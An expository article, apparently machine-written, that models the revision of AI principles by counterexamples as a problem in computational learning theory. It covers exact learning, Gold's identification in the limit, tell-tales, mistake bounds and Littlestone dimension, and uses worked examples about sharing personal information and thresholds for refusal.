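# Exact learning from counterexamples as a model of refining AI principles

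## Revising AI principles by cases, stated as a learning problem

Exact learning is a branch of computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what a procedure can learn from examples and answers. A learner tries to find an unknown rule by proposing a candidate. Someone who knows the rule replies with a case that the candidate gets wrong, and the learner revises. The learning is "exact" because the learner succeeds only when its rule gives the right answer on every case, not just most. For several kinds of rule, mathematicians have proved that this process ends at the right one, sometimes within a known number of corrections.

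People who write principles for AI systems work in a similar way. They draft a principle, look for situations where it gives the wrong result, decide what should have happened, and rewrite the principle. Researchers have run versions of this process as experiments. If the proofs about exact learning apply here, a developer who keeps fixing the principles whenever a bad case comes up will eventually reach the right ones, and might be able to say how long that will take. Whether the proofs apply depends on their assumptions, which become clear only once we state the process precisely.

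### The loop in practice

Suppose a developer writes the principle "The assistant may pass on personal information about someone if that person consented." A tester then describes a woman who once agreed that the assistant could give her address to anyone who asks. A former partner who has harassed her now asks for it. The principle allows the assistant to share the address, but the people the developer consults say it must not. So the developer adds a condition, and the tester looks for a case where the new wording gives the wrong answer.

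Published principles are far longer than this. One well-documented example is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), most updates come from public reports of confusions, edge cases and failures; ambiguities that staff notice during development and testing; changes in the company's own policies; and new capabilities or products. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. The Spec also contains worked examples, usually a hard request near a decision boundary with one compliant and one non-compliant answer. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer supplies the plan, and the non-compliant one dwells on whether the user can justify the venture ethically.

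According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the Spec in September, October and December 2025 and again in August 2026. The October 2025 revision extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, and added examples of how a model should respond to a distressed user without reinforcing a false belief. On 29 October 2026 the company made a larger change, reorganising the text around five values, as it announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), and said it would keep improving the document based on research, real use and public comments.

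Only part of this is revision by cases. The learning model fits edge cases best, though it idealises even those. An edge case that a user reports can show that the text is wrong, as in the loop just described. When a sentence is ambiguous, two reasonable readers take it to require different conduct, so the text does not yet specify a single rule that a case could refute. New products bring in cases that nobody had considered. For example, OpenAI added principles in September 2025 for cases facing agents that act on a user's behalf. A change in company policy alters what the text should contain, even if no case prompted the change.

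A bad output also doesn't settle whether the principle is at fault. OpenAI evaluates a model by checking its behaviour against the Model Spec, but when it revises the Spec, it has to check the text against the verdicts people would endorse. The scenarios it published as Model Spec Evals check models against the text, so a model could pass all of them even if the text gave the wrong answer on some case.

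*Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses for its Claude models, has the same double role. Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude, which describes the document's place in training, but has still rewritten it heavily. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) compared the 2023 and 2026 versions and found that broad values with supporting arguments had largely replaced short, precise rules. This matters for the learning model because a reader can check a case against a short rule almost mechanically, but must use judgment to reach a verdict from a broad value.

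### The terms

A *principle* is a text meant to guide an AI system's conduct. A *rule* is a function that assigns a verdict to every case. The learning theorems are about rules, and a principle expresses a rule only under an interpretation. For example, a cautious reader and a relaxed one would interpret "no harm is foreseeable" as different rules. The other learning terms map fairly directly onto the loop.

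| Part of the loop | Term | Name in learning theory | In the privacy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A described situation on which people can give a verdict | Case | Instance | The former partner asks for the address |
| The answer on a case | Verdict | Label | "Forbidden" |
| A function that assigns a verdict to every case | Rule | Hypothesis or concept | Permitted exactly when the person consented |
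| The set of rules that the developer is able to consider | Hypothesis class | Hypothesis class | The 16 lists of conditions set out below |
| The rule that the developer is trying to find | Target | Target concept | Consented and no harm foreseeable |
| Whoever or whatever answers according to the target | Oracle | Oracle or teacher | The tester and the people consulted |
| A case on which the proposed rule and the target differ | Counterexample | Counterexample | The former partner's request, while the rule asks only for consent |
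| The rules in the class that agree with every verdict so far | Version space | Version space | The 14 rules left after that request |

In symbols, let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of cases and $\mathcal{H}$ the hypothesis class. Each rule $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ assigns "permitted" or "forbidden" to every $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$. If $c$ is the target, a counterexample to $h$ is a case $x$ with $h(x) \neq c(x)$. After verdicts $y_1, \dots, y_t$ on cases $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the version space is

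$$V_t = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : h(x_i) = y_i \text{ for every } i \le t\}.$$

### Sixteen rules about personal information

The privacy example becomes a complete learning problem once the developer limits the form of the rule. The assistant may pass on personal information only when every condition on a list holds, and the developer draws the list from four conditions:

- C: the person consented.
- N: the recipient needs the information.
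- H: no harm is foreseeable from passing it on.
- L: a life is in danger.

Each of the four conditions is either on the list or off it, so there are $2^4 = 16$ rules. The empty list permits everything, and the full list permits only cases where all four conditions hold. Write $S$ for the conditions on the list and $T(x)$ for the conditions that hold in case $x$. The rule $h_S$ permits $x$ exactly when $S \subseteq T(x)$. Learning theorists call rules of this form monotone conjunctions. Let the target be the list {C, H}, which requires consent and no foreseeable harm.

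This target is stipulated to keep the arithmetic simple. Many people would want the assistant to tell a paramedic about an unconscious man's allergies even though he never consented. No rule in the class can allow this and still require consent in other cases, because a condition on a list can only make sharing harder. Each of the four conditions can hold or fail, so there are also 16 kinds of case. If rules could take any form, they could give either verdict on each kind, which makes $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible rules, of which the developer is considering 16.

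One possible run of the loop goes as follows.

| Proposed rule | Case | Conditions that hold | Proposed rule gives | Verdict | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {C} | A former partner who harassed a woman asks for the address that she agreed to share with anyone | C | Permitted | Forbidden | 14 |
| {C, N} | Colleagues who want to buy a cake ask for the birthday that a man agreed to share | C, H | Forbidden | Permitted | 2 |
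| {H} | An acquaintance asks which film a user's sister saw last night; she never agreed to share it | H | Permitted | Forbidden | 1 |

A verdict of "forbidden" eliminates every list whose conditions all hold in the case, since that list would have permitted it. Only C holds in the address case, so the empty list and {C} are eliminated. A verdict of "permitted" eliminates every list containing a condition that fails in the case. The birthday case therefore leaves only the four lists drawn from C and H. The address case already eliminated two of these, so {H} and {C, H} remain. The developer tries the shorter list, {H}, and the film case eliminates it, leaving only {C, H}.

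The number of rules left depends heavily on which case the tester chooses. The tester could have answered the second proposal, {C, N}, with a different counterexample, in which the person consented and the recipient needs the information but harm is foreseeable. That case would have left 12 rules rather than 2. A case can also be useful without being a counterexample. If the tester had opened with the birthday case, the first proposal, {C}, would have given the right verdict, and that verdict would still have cut the 16 rules to 4.

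Other cases are useless. When all four conditions hold, every one of the 16 rules gives "permitted", so learning that verdict eliminates none of them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes much the same complaint about the October revision of the Model Spec, objecting that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so fail to teach a reader or a model what to do in difficult cases. In learning terms, an example that every plausible reading of the text already gets right leaves the version space unchanged.

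*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how judges make a rule's meaning more definite by applying it to a diverse set of cases, and how several possible rules may still fit the precedents equally well. A judge then chooses among them by appeal to justice, policy or principle. The learner cannot make such an appeal. When the developer had {H} and {C, H} left, the verdicts fit both lists equally well, and only a case with no foreseeable harm and no consent could separate them.

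### Two jobs for the oracle

The table lists the tester and the people consulted together as the oracle, but they do different jobs. The tester finds a case on which the proposed rule and the target differ, and the people consulted give the right verdict on it. Learning theory captures this difference with two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, the learner supplies a case and asks for the verdict, so answering takes only judgment. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a rule and asks whether it is the target, and the oracle answers yes or gives a counterexample. To answer, the oracle has to search through all the cases as well as judge the one it finds.

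The theory can merge the two jobs because its oracle knows the target. In *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) use equivalence queries to model deployed systems that developers update from user feedback. They separate the two jobs, but note that this makes no difference when there are only two possible verdicts, because if "permitted" is wrong, the answer is "forbidden". This holds for a certified counterexample, but a tester working on a moral principle only suspects that the principle gets a case wrong, and somebody still has to decide whether it does.

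A failed search leaves a wrong rule in place unnoticed, while a wrong judgment can make the learner rule out the target. Suppose the people consulted had mistakenly answered "permitted" on the former partner's request. Only the empty list and {C} agree with that verdict, so the learner would have removed the target from the version space at the first step, and later correct verdicts could not have restored it.

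### The convergence argument

The hope that revision by cases ends at the right principle rests on an argument with five premises.

1. There is one target, and it stays fixed throughout.
2. The target is in the hypothesis class.
3. Every verdict agrees with the target.
4. Whenever the current rule is wrong, a counterexample turns up.
5. The hypothesis class is limited enough, and the learner never proposes a rule that contradicts a past verdict.

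The conclusion is that after finitely many revisions the current rule is the target, and the revisions end there.

Premise 5 combines a condition on the class with a condition on the learner. Without the condition on the learner, a developer could return to a rule that had already been refuted. For example, the address case refutes {C}, the birthday case refutes {C, N}, and a developer who has forgotten the address case goes back to {C}. The condition on the class allows a verdict on one case to bear on others. If all 65,536 rules were candidates, the developer would learn about only one kind of case from each verdict and nothing about the other 15. What counts as "limited enough" varies from theorem to theorem. A finite class is the simplest way to meet the condition, but some infinite classes also meet it.

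Premises 1 and 2 are true for the 16 lists because the example stipulates them, but nobody can stipulate them for a moral principle. OpenAI writes that its models often operate where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". Beltoft and colleagues propose that an AI constitution should mark some provisions as contested and print the minority's wording beside the majority's. For a contested provision, it is unclear which single target premise 1 refers to or what would make a verdict satisfy premise 3.

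Learning theory offers several guarantees that rest on different premises, rather than one theorem that uses all five. Identification in the limit guarantees that the learner will settle on a correct rule after finitely many changes, but not that it will know when it has done so. It replaces premise 4 with a condition on the stream of cases, for instance that every case eventually appears. A mistake bound limits the number of wrong predictions, whatever order the cases come in. It doesn't need premise 4, but the learner may hold a wrong rule indefinitely if the cases that would expose it never arrive. Learning from equivalence queries uses premise 4 at full strength, which lets the learner find out when it has reached the target.

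## Identification in the limit: reaching the right rule without knowing it

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold published a mathematical model of learning a language from examples. A learner receives an endless stream of data about an unknown language and, after each item, guesses which language it is. Under the definition in Gold's abstract (reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography), the learner succeeds if it eventually settles on the correct guess, even if it doesn't know when it has done so.

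Gold treated a language simply as a set of strings, and a rule about conduct also amounts to a set, the cases it permits. Finding out which sentences belong to a language is therefore the same mathematical problem as finding out which cases a rule permits.

Let $d_1, d_2, d_3, \dots$ be the stream, and let $g_t$ be the learner's guess after the first $t$ items, written as a description of some rule. The learner identifies the target $c$ on this stream if, after some step $T$, $g_t$ never changes and describes $c$. It identifies a hypothesis class if it identifies every target in the class on every stream the teacher could present for that target. $T$ can depend on the target and the stream, and the definition doesn't limit its size.

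*Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, a survey by Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), describes two kinds of stream that Gold considered. An *informant* presents every case with its verdict. A *text* presents only the permitted cases, each at least once. In both, the teacher chooses the order and may repeat cases. A developer who collects examples labelled as good or bad conduct has something like an informant, while one who collects only examples of good conduct has something like a text.

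### Learning by enumeration

Suppose we can list the rules in the hypothesis class as $h_1, h_2, h_3, \dots$, even if the list never ends. The learner always guesses the first rule on the list that agrees with every verdict so far. Gold called this identification by enumeration.

With an informant, a learner that always guesses the first rule on the list consistent with the verdicts so far will eventually settle on a correct rule. Let $h_z$ be the first rule on the list that equals the target. Each earlier rule $h_i$ gives a different verdict from the target on at least one case $x_i$. Every case appears eventually, so $x_i$ appears at some step $t_i$, and from then on the learner cannot guess $h_i$. After step $T = \max_{i<z} t_i$, the learner has ruled out every earlier rule. No verdict contradicts $h_z$, so the learner guesses it from then on.

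Suppose a developer thinks that consent to pass on a home address may lapse, but doesn't know when. The cases are requests that arrive 1, 2, 3 or more days after the person consented. Let $R_n$ be the rule that permits sharing up to day $n$ and forbids it afterwards, and let $R_\infty$ be the rule that always permits it. The developer lists the rules as $R_\infty, R_1, R_2, R_3, \dots$, and the target is $R_{30}$.

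| Case | Verdict | Guess | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 12 | Permitted | $R_\infty$ | $R_\infty$ and every $R_n$ from 12 up |
| Day 400 | Forbidden | $R_{12}$ | $R_{12}$ to $R_{399}$ |
| Day 30 | Permitted | $R_{30}$ | $R_{30}$ to $R_{399}$ |
| Day 45 | Forbidden | $R_{30}$ | $R_{30}$ to $R_{44}$ |
| Day 31 | Forbidden | $R_{30}$ | $R_{30}$ |

The developer reaches the right rule at the third verdict, when 369 wrong rules still fit, but can be sure of it only at the fifth. If consent never lapsed, the first guess would have been right, but the developer could never be sure, because no finite number of verdicts excludes a later lapse. Lange and colleagues note that, in general, no procedure can decide whether a learner has reached its final guess.

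There is also no bound on how long this takes. The teacher could present the day 12 case a million times before the first "forbidden". Counting changes of guess instead of steps helps a little, since the guess only moves down the list. $R_{30}$ is 31st, so the developer will change the guess at most 30 times before reaching it. But the developer doesn't know the target's place on the list, and no single maximum holds for every $R_n$. Some classes do have a fixed maximum number of errors, but Gold's definition doesn't require one.

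Enumeration covers far more than rules about dates. Every principle is a finite text, and anyone can in theory list all such texts, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. If a fixed interpretation turns each text into a rule, and someone can work out each rule's verdict on any case, the method will eventually reach any rule that anybody could write down. This is a strong guarantee in theory, but the method is useless in practice because even with only 26 letters and a space, there are about $10^{143}$ texts of exactly 100 characters.

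### Learning from approved conduct alone

Now suppose that the developer sees only approved cases of sharing. Enumeration starts with $R_\infty$, which permits everything, so no approved case can contradict it. If the target is $R_{30}$, the developer stays with $R_\infty$ forever. Moving $R_\infty$ down the list doesn't solve the problem, because it must still come somewhere. If it comes right after $R_{49}$, the developer will reach it and never leave it whenever the target is $R_{50}$ or anything longer.

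Gold proved that if a class contains every finite set of cases and at least one infinite set, no learner can identify it from permitted cases alone. For any given learner, the proof constructs a stream of permitted cases on which that learner fails.

1. Let $a_1, a_2, a_3, \dots$ be the members of the infinite set.
2. Present $a_1$ again and again until the learner guesses $\{a_1\}$. It has to do so eventually, because $a_1, a_1, a_1, \dots$ is a legitimate stream for $\{a_1\}$.
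3. Then present $a_2$ again and again until the learner guesses $\{a_1, a_2\}$, and carry on in the same way with $a_3$, $a_4$ and so on.
4. If the learner fails to make the required guess at some stage, the stream stays at that stage forever and the learner has failed on a finite set in the class.
5. If it makes every required guess, the whole stream contains every member of the infinite set and nothing else. The infinite set is then a possible target, and the learner has changed its guess infinitely often, so it has failed on that one.

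The proof uses only a growing chain of sets and their union. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) states the theorem in this more general form. The consent rules form such a chain, with $a_n$ as the request on day $n$, so nobody can identify them from approved requests alone. For principles in general, the theorem implies that if the developer's hypotheses include a chain of ever wider permissions and the permission with no limit, no method of inferring the rule from approved conduct is guaranteed to settle on the right one.

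Johnson corrects several misreadings of the theorem. Whether a class of rules can be learned depends on how the rules relate to one another, not on how complex each one is. An infinite class in which no two sets share a member is trivial to learn, because a single example identifies the set. The theorem also applies to every possible learner, including those that prefer simple rules or notice when an expected kind of example is missing.

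In ordinary life, though, people do learn from what they don't see. If a company approved thousands of requests over a year, and all of them came within 30 days of consent, most people would conclude that consent lapses. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, points out that Gold's model doesn't allow this inference, since seeing an example once counts the same as seeing it a million times. The inference requires a probabilistic assumption about how the examples arise. Johnson makes the related objection that Gold requires success on every stream, however bizarre, while actual learners face only normal ones.

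These objections limit what the theorem shows about learning in practice, but they help a developer only if the approved examples are a fair sample. Examples in a published document usually aren't, because an editor picks them to illustrate a point. If no example shows sharing after day 30, the editor may not have thought of one.

The more dependable remedy is to include forbidden cases, as OpenAI's Model Spec does in its worked examples. In the consent example, a single refusal is enough to make the developer abandon $R_\infty$.

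### When approved examples are enough

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes a learner can identify from permitted cases alone. Her condition uses what she called a tell-tale. A tell-tale for a set $L$ in the class is a finite set $T \subseteq L$ such that no other set $L'$ in the class satisfies

$$T \subseteq L' \subsetneq L.$$

Once the learner has seen all of $T$, no narrower rule in the class fits the examples, so it can safely guess $L$. Angluin proved that a class is identifiable from permitted cases exactly when every set in it has a tell-tale and a computer program can list the tell-tale's members, even if the program never indicates that the list is complete. The learner again works down a list of rules, but it guesses a rule only if the examples include every member of that rule's tell-tale listed so far. It can't get stuck on a rule that is too wide, because part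 of that rule's tell-tale lies outside the target and will never appear among the examples.

Each of the sixteen rules about personal information has a tell-tale consisting of a single case, one where exactly the conditions on the rule's list hold. Any other list that permits this case leaves out at least one of those conditions and adds none, so it permits everything the first list permits and more. The birthday case, where only C and H hold, is a tell-tale for {C, H}. A developer could start from the full list and always guess the longest list that fits the approved cases. After seeing the birthday case, the developer would settle on {C, H} for good, and any earlier guesses would have erred only by being too strict.

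A small change in what the developer considers possible can leave a rule without a tell-tale. Suppose the topics a user might ask about are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the developer knows that exactly one is off limits. The developer can then reach the right rule from approved answers alone by guessing the lowest-numbered topic that has no approved answer yet. If topic 7 is off limits, the guess settles on 7 once approved answers on topics 1 to 6 have appeared. But if the developer also considers it possible that no topic is off limits, the rule "every topic is permitted" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of approved topics leaves out some topic $n$, and "every topic except $n$" fits the same examples and permits less. Shafer gives both classes of rules in terms of numbers, the first as an example and the second as an exercise.

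Tell-tales also explain why verdicts of both kinds are much more useful than verdicts of only one kind. As Shafer notes, we can treat a case and its verdict as a single item. Two different rules disagree about some case, so each rule's set of case-verdict pairs contains a pair the other lacks, and neither set can lie inside the other. The learner therefore can't get stuck on a rule that is too wide.

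With approved examples alone, revising a principle only when an example contradicts it can keep a learner from finding the right rule, even though the policy seems sensible. Lange and colleagues discuss learners that follow this policy, which are called "conservative". A conservative learner that identifies every rule in its class never guesses one that is too wide along the way. But for some classes that a computer can identify from approved examples, no conservative learner succeeds, because the learner sometimes has to abandon a guess that fits everything it has seen.

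### What the model offers someone revising principles

Under Gold's model, a developer who collects verdicts of both kinds has reason to expect that revision will end. The hypothesis class can be infinite, the order of cases doesn't matter, and nobody has to search for counterexamples to the current wording, as long as every case comes up eventually. That condition is demanding, since some kinds of case may never come up.

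Gold's model does not specify when revision will end, and the developer cannot tell a final pause from a temporary one. In July 2026, between the December and August revisions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a reader could have said only that it had been stable for seven months. Even seven years of stability would not show that revision had ended, because the teacher in Gold's model may withhold a decisive case for any length of time.

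Stable wording isn't necessary either. Gold requires the learner to settle on one description, but Lange and colleagues describe a weaker standard, "behaviourally correct" learning, which lets the learner switch forever between descriptions of the right rule. Developers who keep rewording a principle for clarity, without changing the outcome in any case, could meet this standard without ever meeting Gold's. So counting edits is a poor way to judge whether a principle has converged.

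### Acting acceptably without identifying the rule

An AI system may not need to identify the rule if it only has to act acceptably. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied a version of Gold's game in which the learner produces a new string at each step instead of naming the language. The learner sees only strings from the target language, and nobody tells it whether its own strings are valid. It succeeds if, from some step on, every string it produces belongs to the target language and is not one it has already been shown.

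They proved that this is possible for every class whose members can be listed, provided each set in the class is infinite. The topic example shows how generation can succeed where identification fails. Suppose again that at most one topic is off limits, and that the assistant always answers on the second-lowest topic that has no approved answer yet. If topic 7 is off limits, then once topics 1 to 6 have approved answers, 7 is the lowest remaining topic and the assistant always skips it. If nothing is off limits, every answer is acceptable, but the assistant never finds out which of the two cases is true.

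The general proof uses the same cautious approach for a list of sets $L_1, L_2, L_3, \dots$. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a set critical at step $t$ if it contains every example so far and is a subset of every earlier set on the list that also contains them. Of any two critical sets, the later is therefore a subset of the earlier. The target eventually becomes critical and stays critical, because any earlier set that lacks a member of the target is ruled out once that member appears as an example. At step $t$ the learner finds the last critical set among the first $t$ sets and produces a new string from it. Once the target is critical and among the first $t$ sets, the chosen set is either the target or a subset of it, so the string is valid.

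For a finite class, they also proved that a fixed number of distinct examples is enough for generation, whatever the target and the order. Identification has no such number, even with two rules. If one rule permits every case and the other permits only even-numbered cases, the teacher can present any number of even-numbered cases without revealing which rule is the target. A learner that generates only even-numbered cases is right from the start under either rule. For infinite classes, when the learner succeeds can depend on both the target and the order of examples, as *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) notes. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) extends the theory to classes too large to list, but its theorem doesn't bound the number of examples either.

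Acting acceptably can therefore be easier than stating the right principle, because a system can keep to conduct that all the remaining plausible rules permit, or at least to part of what the target permits. But the learner in this theorem chooses what to produce, while an assistant usually has to respond to what a user asks, such as a question about topic 7. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their model to prompts, where the learner has to produce a valid continuation of a string that the adversary supplies. If declining is always valid, the assistant can decline everything and has nothing to learn. If declining can be wrong, the assistant has to work out whether topic 7 is permitted, and the difficulty that Gold found returns. A teacher can leave a topic out of the approved examples and keep asking about it until the assistant declines, then add it to the approved examples and start again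 with another topic. If every topic is permitted, the assistant will wrongly decline infinitely often.

The theorem also allows the learner to be very narrow. An assistant that only helps with a few safe kinds of request would meet the theorem's requirement but be of little use to most people. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that their method may produce strings from ever thinner parts of the target, which they compare to mode collapse, where a generative model loses variety. They asked whether every method must lose breadth this way, and much of the later work is about breadth. *Language Generation* (2025) describes one proposal, "representative" generation, which requires the output to contain different segments of the language in roughly the proportions found in the data.

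The learner can make any number of early mistakes, as long as they eventually stop. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) even lets errors continue forever and scores the learner by precision and recall, roughly the share of its output that is valid and the share of the language it covers. Such standards may be reasonable for text generation. But when a mistake means that an assistant gives a woman's address to a former partner who harassed her, it isn't enough for mistakes to stop eventually, especially since the learner gets no signal when it makes one.

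A learner that only generates valid strings also doesn't produce a principle that people can read. Developers write principles partly so that other people can see what a system is supposed to do and object to it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner works from a provisional set at each step, but that set may keep changing forever and never equal the target, even after every new string it generates is valid.

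## Mistake bounds: how many errors a learner can make

Gold's definition doesn't limit the number of errors, but for many hypothesis classes, some learner is guaranteed to make no more than a number of wrong predictions fixed in advance, such as four. Most work on such limits uses the model that Littlestone (1988) set out in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*.

In each round, a case arrives, the learner predicts the verdict, and then it finds out the true verdict, which always agrees with one fixed target. Littlestone assumes nothing about where the cases come from, so an adversary may choose each one after seeing the learner's earlier predictions. An assistant is in a similar position, since it has to respond to whatever users ask. Its developers rarely find out the right verdict on every response, but they don't need to, because a learner can keep the same bound on its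 mistakes while changing its hypothesis only after it makes one.

Let $\hat{y}_t$ be the learner's prediction in round $t$. The worst case for a learner $A$ on a class $\mathcal{H}$ is

$$M_A(\mathcal{H}) = \max_{c,\,x_1,x_2,\dots} \left|\{t : \hat{y}_t \neq c(x_t)\}\right|,$$

where $c$ ranges over the rules in $\mathcal{H}$ and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ over all sequences of cases. Any number at least this large is a mistake bound for $A$.

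### Halving the version space

The halving algorithm predicts by majority vote. Each rule in the version space votes on the new case, and the learner predicts the more popular verdict. If that prediction is wrong, at least half of the rules were wrong too, and the learner discards them. After $m$ mistakes, at most $|\mathcal{H}|/2^m$ rules remain. The target always survives, so this number can't fall below 1, which gives

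$$m \le \log_2 |\mathcal{H}|.$$

For the sixteen rules about personal information, the learner makes at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ mistakes.

The learner makes only one mistake on the three cases from the earlier run, if it predicts "forbidden" whenever the vote is tied. In the address case, 14 of the 16 lists forbid sharing, which is correct. In the birthday case, 12 of the remaining 14 forbid it, but the majority is wrong, and only {H} and {C, H} are left. These two give different verdicts on the film, and the tie-breaking rule happens to pick the right one.

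An adversary can still force any learner to make four mistakes on this class. It presents four cases, each with exactly one condition failing. When only C fails, the eight lists containing C forbid sharing and the other eight permit it, so the adversary can declare whichever verdict the learner did not predict. It does the same for N, H and L. Exactly one list fits all four verdicts, and that list could have been the target from the start.

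The majority's verdicts don't always form a rule in the class, so a proper learner, which may propose only rules from the class, cannot always use this method. Braverman and colleagues give the example of learning a ranking, where one majority of the remaining rankings may put A above B, another B above C, and another C above A. Halving also permanently discards the target if the feedback is wrong even once, whereas the weighted majority variant only reduces the influence of rules that disagree with the feedback.

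### Striking out conditions

With 30 conditions instead of four, the halving algorithm would have to check each case against over a billion lists. The simpler method that worked for approved cases alone keeps only one list. It starts with all 30 conditions, and whenever the list forbids a case that turns out to be permitted, the learner removes every condition that failed in that case.

| Case | Conditions that hold | Current list | Prediction | Verdict | Correction |
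|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The former partner asks for the address | C | {C, N, H, L} | Forbidden | Forbidden | None |
| A courier asks for the address that a customer agreed to share for deliveries | C, N, H | {C, N, H, L} | Forbidden | Permitted | Strike out L |
| The colleagues ask for the birthday | C, H | {C, N, H} | Forbidden | Permitted | Strike out N |
| The acquaintance asks about the film | H | {C, H} | Forbidden | Forbidden | None |

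Each mistake removes at least one condition from the list, and never one that belongs there. If $k$ of the $n$ conditions belong on the list, the learner makes at most $n - k$ mistakes, or two when the target is {C, H}. The learner errs only by being too strict, so it may withhold a birthday it could have shared, but it never gives the address to the former partner.

This method can make many mistakes when the list of possible conditions is long. If the developer starts with 1,024 conditions and only two belong, striking out the rest could take 1,022 mistakes. Littlestone's main result is an algorithm called Winnow that makes far fewer mistakes when most conditions are irrelevant. He states it for rules that apply when at least one of several features is present, and it carries over because a list forbids sharing when at least one of its conditions fails. Winnow starts each condition with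 a weight of 1 and predicts "forbidden" when the weights of the failing conditions add up to more than a threshold. It doubles the weights of the failing conditions after a wrong "permitted" and sets them to zero after a wrong "forbidden". With $n$ possible conditions, $k$ of which belong, and a threshold of $n/2$, Winnow makes at most $2k \log_2 n + 2$ mistakes, or 42 in this example.

Winnow makes fewer mistakes, but some of its 42 may be disclosures rather than refusals, because at the start it permits sharing unless more than 512 conditions fail. A developer who minds disclosures much more than refusals might reasonably prefer the method with the worse bound.

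### Mistake trees and the Littlestone dimension

The number of possible rules gives an upper limit on mistakes, but the best achievable limit can be lower. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 topics is off limits. Halving guarantees at most $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ mistakes, but a learner that predicts "permitted" until it is wrong makes at most one, since that mistake reveals the forbidden topic.

Littlestone found the exact minimum using mistake trees. Each branching point in a mistake tree is labeled with a case and has one branch for "permitted" and one for "forbidden". A complete tree of depth $d$ has $2^d$ paths from top to bottom, each passing through $d$ cases. The class *shatters* the tree if, for every path, some rule in the class gives the verdicts along it. The Littlestone dimension of the class, $\mathrm{Ldim}(\mathcal{H})$, is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters.

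The four cases used to force four mistakes form such a tree for the sixteen lists. All branching points on the same level use the same case. The first level uses the case where only C fails, the second uses the case where only N fails, and so on. Each of the 16 paths matches one list. A tree of depth 5 would need 32 rules, but there are only 16, so the dimension is 4.

No learner can guarantee fewer than $d = \mathrm{Ldim}(\mathcal{H})$ mistakes. The adversary starts at the top of the deepest tree that the class shatters, presents the case there, declares the learner's prediction wrong, and moves down the branch for the opposite verdict. It can do this $d$ times, and shattering guarantees that some rule in the class fits all its verdicts.

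A learner can also limit its mistakes to this number. When a case $x$ arrives, the learner splits the version space into the rules that permit $x$ and the rules that forbid it. It then predicts the verdict of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension, even if the other group has more rules.

1. Suppose the version space has dimension $d$. The two groups can't both have dimension $d$, because placing $x$ above their two trees would make a tree of depth $d + 1$.
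2. The group with the smaller dimension therefore has dimension at most $d - 1$. After a mistake, this is the group that remains.
3. Each mistake thus lowers the dimension by at least one.
4. At dimension 0 only one rule remains, since any two rules disagree on some case and that case would make a tree of depth 1. The learner then makes no more mistakes.

Littlestone proved this for finite classes. *Bounds in Query Learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2019) gives a short version of the argument that also covers infinite classes of finite dimension.

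Majority voting can do worse than this learner. Littlestone's example has nine rules and eight cases. Five of the rules each forbid a single case, a different one each. The other four all forbid a sixth case and differ only on the last two cases, where they cover every combination of verdicts. On the sixth case, the majority votes "permitted" by five to four. If that prediction is wrong, the four remaining rules can cause two more mistakes, for a total of three. The optimal learner predicts "forbidden" because the group of four is harder to learn. This learner never makes more than two mistakes.

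### How likely must serious harm be before refusal is required?

Suppose everyone agrees on the probability that any given request will lead to serious harm, and the assistant must refuse whenever this probability reaches some cut-off. The developer doesn't know the cut-off but considers 1,024 equally spaced possibilities. This class contains as many rules as the one in the example with one forbidden topic, but it is far harder to learn.

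The adversary first presents a request that the lower 512 cut-offs forbid and the upper 512 permit. It answers the opposite of whatever the learner predicts, so the learner makes a mistake and 512 cut-offs remain possible. The adversary then splits the remaining cut-offs in the same way until only one is left, which takes ten mistakes in total. Halving never makes more than ten mistakes, so the dimension is exactly 10. For $c$ cut-offs, the dimension is $\lfloor \log_2 c \rfloor$. Daga and Ramu (2026) note this in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, where they extend the result to rules with more than one cut-off.

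A principle might have two cut-offs if the assistant should add a warning when harm is likely enough to mention but not likely enough to require refusal. On a scale with 1,023 levels of probability, Daga and Ramu's formula gives 18 forced mistakes, slightly fewer than the 20 that two separate searches of ten each would suggest. The obvious method is to wait for the first case that needs a warning and then search for each end of the range. Daga and Ramu show that for about half of all scales with fewer than 100,000 levels, an adversary can force this method to make one more mistake than necessary.

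If the cut-off can be any number between 0 and 1, the adversary can always find another probability to ask about between any two possible cut-offs. The Littlestone dimension is therefore infinite, and no learner can guarantee a maximum number of mistakes. The same is true of the rules $R_1, R_2, R_3, \dots$ about when consent lapses, because they include chains of every finite length.

An infinite dimension is less of a problem than it sounds, because the forced mistakes concern smaller and smaller differences. After ten mistakes, the remaining possible cut-offs span less than a tenth of a percentage point. If differences that small don't matter, the developer can round the cut-off to the nearest tenth of a point, which leaves about a thousand possibilities and again limits the mistakes to nine or ten. The adversary also has to keep finding requests inside a shrinking gap, where random requests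 would rarely fall. The usual measure of difficulty for random cases, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is only 1 for cut-offs of this kind.

### When the mistakes come and what they cost

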